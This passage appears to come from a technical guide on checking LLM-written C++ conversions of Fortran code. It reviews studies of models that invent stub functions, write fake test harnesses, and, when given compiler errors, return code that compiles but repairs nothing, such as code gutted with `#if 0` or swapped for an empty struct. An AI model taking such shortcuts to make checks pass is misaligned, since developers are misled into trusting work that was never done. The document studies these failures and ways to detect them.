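A trimmer can also start from the requested function and keep everything it calls. If the requested function is `pair_force` and the output also contains `damp` and `main`, the trimmer keeps `damp` because `pair_force` calls it, and deletes `main` because nothing calls it. This removes the demonstration in `main` but keeps the invented formula in `damp`. Guo and colleagues used the same rule to label wanted code in their study of excess tokens.

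LLMigrate's stricter rule keeps only the requested function, so it removes `damp` but would also remove a legitimate helper such as `sq`. For conversion, a safer rule is to delete `main` and any function listed in the index under another file, keep helpers that come from the Fortran file, and add the missing headers.

The trimmed file then has to go through the whole check again, because the remaining call may work correctly only with the deleted `damp`. A call such as `damp(r * r)` would still compile and link, so only a test would catch the error. The script should also log each deletion, because if models keep inventing the same function, its entry in the prompt probably lacks something.

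Deleting `main` is wrong when the task is to translate a complete program. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* describes the opposite fault, where models translated the logic correctly but left out the call that starts it. The programs ran but printed nothing, so they failed their tests. A simple rule that checked for the missing call reliably caught and corrected the fault.

### HarnessAgent's check for fakes

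The fuzzing study by Yang and colleagues best measures how much checking for invented definitions helps. In it, HarnessAgent parses each harness with Tree-sitter and looks for a function with the same name as the function under test. If it finds one, it rejects the harness and the model tries again.

The check covers only that name, so it would have missed `create_buffer_mock`, the setup function that a model invented for `dns_message_parse`. That harness failed to compile anyway, and one of the errors was "no previous prototype", which means that the file defined a function that no header had declared. GCC's `-Wmissing-declarations` option gives a similar warning for C++, and it would flag `damping_factor` unless the helper was `static`. A conversion project should also compare the output with every name in the index, since a target file may call many external functions.

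Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the check by turning it off. The success rate after three attempts fell by 12.31 percentage points in C (8 of 65 functions) and 17.98 in C++ (32 of 178). Their definition of success already excluded harnesses with a fake version of the function under test, so the drop does not come from counting fakes differently. Without the check, HarnessAgent could accept a fake and stop. The check made the model keep trying, and it apparently then wrote a real harness for these 40 functions.

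The benefit was much smaller in their earlier experiment on 85 C functions. Across four models and two kinds of context, rejecting fakes raised the number of genuine harnesses from 414 to 439. GPT-5-Mini, the model used in the later test, accounted for only five of the extra 25. It is unclear why the check helped so much more in HarnessAgent.

A harness can also call the real function incorrectly. When Yang and colleagues ran HarnessAgent on 11 projects, it found 15 real bugs and produced 43 false alarms, mainly because harnesses skipped required setup, mishandled memory or passed invalid arguments. For `pair_force`, the equivalent mistake would be calling the real `damp` before `damp_setup`. A check for invented definitions cannot detect this mistake.

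### Compiling a function by itself

When the full project is unavailable or does not build yet, ordinary software can supply the missing declarations, so the model does not have to invent them.

*Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (Nepal, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for single C and C++ functions. The tool adds standard headers, runs the compiler in a mode that checks the code without producing a program, and reads the errors. For each missing name, it writes a declaration and tries again, up to six times. Unknown functions become declarations that accept any arguments, unknown types become pointers to a generic structure, and other unknown names become integer variables.

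Suppose the model returned a correct `pair_force` but forgot to include `damp.hpp`. The compiler would report that it did not recognize `damp`, and the tool would add this line above the function:

```cpp
int damp(...);
```

The code would then pass the check despite the wrong return type, because the check never runs the code. Neither the model nor the tool has to write a body for `damp`.

Because the tool does not link or run anything, it would also pass the `exp(-r)` version and the stub. It would pass a call to the nonexistent `damping_factor` too, since it declares any function it does not recognize. A conversion project can prevent the last error by generating declarations only for names in the index, with their real types.

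Nepal and colleagues used the tool to test three small models' repairs of 203 functions with known security flaws. Only 3–5% of the repairs compiled. About 64% of the failures had causes other than the models' code. Missing project code caused about 44% of the failures, even with the generated declarations, and another 15–19% occurred because the dataset had lost the functions' return types. Compiling the same repairs under the 1989 rules for C roughly doubled or tripled the number that succeeded. A failure in this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that the model wrote bad code, and the real build is a better check when available.

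### Stand-ins written by a model

Ke and colleagues tested each function with mocks, which are stand-ins that replay recorded values. If nobody has recorded values for `damp`, a model may have to write the mock itself.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write mocks. Its benchmark, MockBench, has 165 tasks from real projects, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. For each task, the researchers took a working set of tests and removed the mocks, their replies, and the assertions about how the code called them. A model or coding agent then had to write all three again.

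The study covered six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three agent programs: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The agents all used the model DeepSeek-v4-pro and had five minutes per task. Ning and colleagues removed the code the mocks replaced from the agents' copy of the project, so the agents could not read it, much as a model converting `force.f90` cannot see `damp.f90`.

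The first row of the table shows the percentage of test cases that passed. The other rows show how closely the output matched the reference tests, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Average | Java, models alone | Java, agents | Python, models alone | Python, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases passed | 56.2% | 81.0% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Which objects to replace | 77.7 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| What the mocks reply | 62.4 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 49.5 |
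| How the code should call them | 61.6 | 62.4 | 72.4 | 44.6 |

In Java, the agents' mocks ran far more often but were only slightly closer to the reference. DeepSeek passed 44.1% of the Java tests on its own and 71–89% inside the agents. In Python, the agents' mocks ran no more often on average, and their replies and assertions were much less faithful. DeepSeek alone scored 64.5 on the Python mocks' replies, while the agents averaged 49.5, so a weaker model does not explain the difference. More time helped the agents' tests run, up to a point, but did not make the mocks more faithful.

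The scores probably understate quality somewhat, because a reply can differ from the reference and still be reasonable. Agents that ran out of time could also return nothing, which lowered their scores. Even among the Python replies the agents did write, only 54% matched the reference, compared with 69% for the models alone.

These results favor recorded values for `damp`. The test should also check what the code passes to the mock. Suppose the mock always returns 0.400704, the correct value for r = 2, and the converted `pair_force` calls `damp(r * r)` by mistake. The force still comes out as 0.100176, so the test passes. An assertion that `damp` received 2 would catch the error.

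### Sending a failure back

Giving the error from a failed check to the model can lead it to invent the missing code. The quickest fix for "undefined reference to `damp(double)`" is to write a body for `damp`, which the check is supposed to prevent.

Nepal and colleagues saw models take this kind of shortcut. They gave two versions of a small model three rounds to produce code that compiled, returning the compiler's errors after each failure. For one version, the share of outputs that compiled rose from 3.9% to 9.4%, but some of the newly compiling outputs repaired nothing. One replaced the whole function with a class declaration, another replaced it with a structure containing only the comment "your fields here", and a third disabled part of the function with `#if 0` and `#endif`. The researchers found 14 such outputs but did not search exhaustively. Larger models may do this less often,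 though DeepSeek V3.2's fake harnesses suggest size alone does not prevent it.

The script should first check whether an error needs to go to the model. HarnessAgent treats an undefined reference as a likely build problem and tries the project's other build targets before prompting the model for a fix. If the compiler can't find a header, HarnessAgent adds the missing folder to the build settings itself. Without this error sorting, the success rate was 6.2 points lower for C and 7.7 points lower for C++.

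When the model does need to make a change, the message should include the facts that make a stub unnecessary. *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (Bach, Razafindranto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for AMD's openSIL firmware. The system gives the model a "do-not-redefine" list of existing functions and a fixed set of header lines. It also looks for an existing stand-in before creating a new one, and makes small edits based on compiler and linker errors. It produced tests that compiled for 73 of 76 functions, but the paper doesn't compare results with and without the list, so it's unclear how much the list helped.

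For `force.cpp`, the script could handle failures as follows:

| Failure | Who fixes it | What to send the model |
|---|---|---|
| `force.cpp` defines `damp` | The model | The location of the real `damp`, and an instruction to delete the copy and keep the call |
| The linker can't find `damp`, but `damp.cpp` defines it | The build script | Nothing |
| The linker can't find `damp`, and no file defines it | A developer | Nothing, and `damp` stays under `unresolved` |
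| The linker can't find `damping_factor` | The model | The original Fortran call and the entry for `damp` |
| The force is wrong | The model, once a test of `damp` alone has passed | One failing input with its expected and actual results |

A message for the first row could be:

```
force.cpp defines damp, but src/damp.cpp already defines it and the build
links that file. Delete the body of damp from force.cpp and include
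"damp.hpp". Keep the call to damp in pair_force. Do not add a replacement
under another name. If the call does not match the declaration in damp.hpp,
correct the call.
```

When the converted code computes a wrong force, the script should leave some of the recorded results out of its message to the model. A model given the correct forces at every test distance could fit a formula to them. If it receives only the result at r = 2, the tests at 0.1 and 5 remain a fair check.

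Every repair has to go through all six steps again, and the script should use `nm` to confirm that `pair_force` is still in the compiled file. A parser that ignores preprocessor lines would list the function as present even if it were between `#if 0` and `#endif`. After two failed repairs, it may help to start again from the original prompt with the missing fact added, since the conversation now contains an invented `damp` that the model could copy. If that fails too, the script should stop and give the developer the last error and the function's name.
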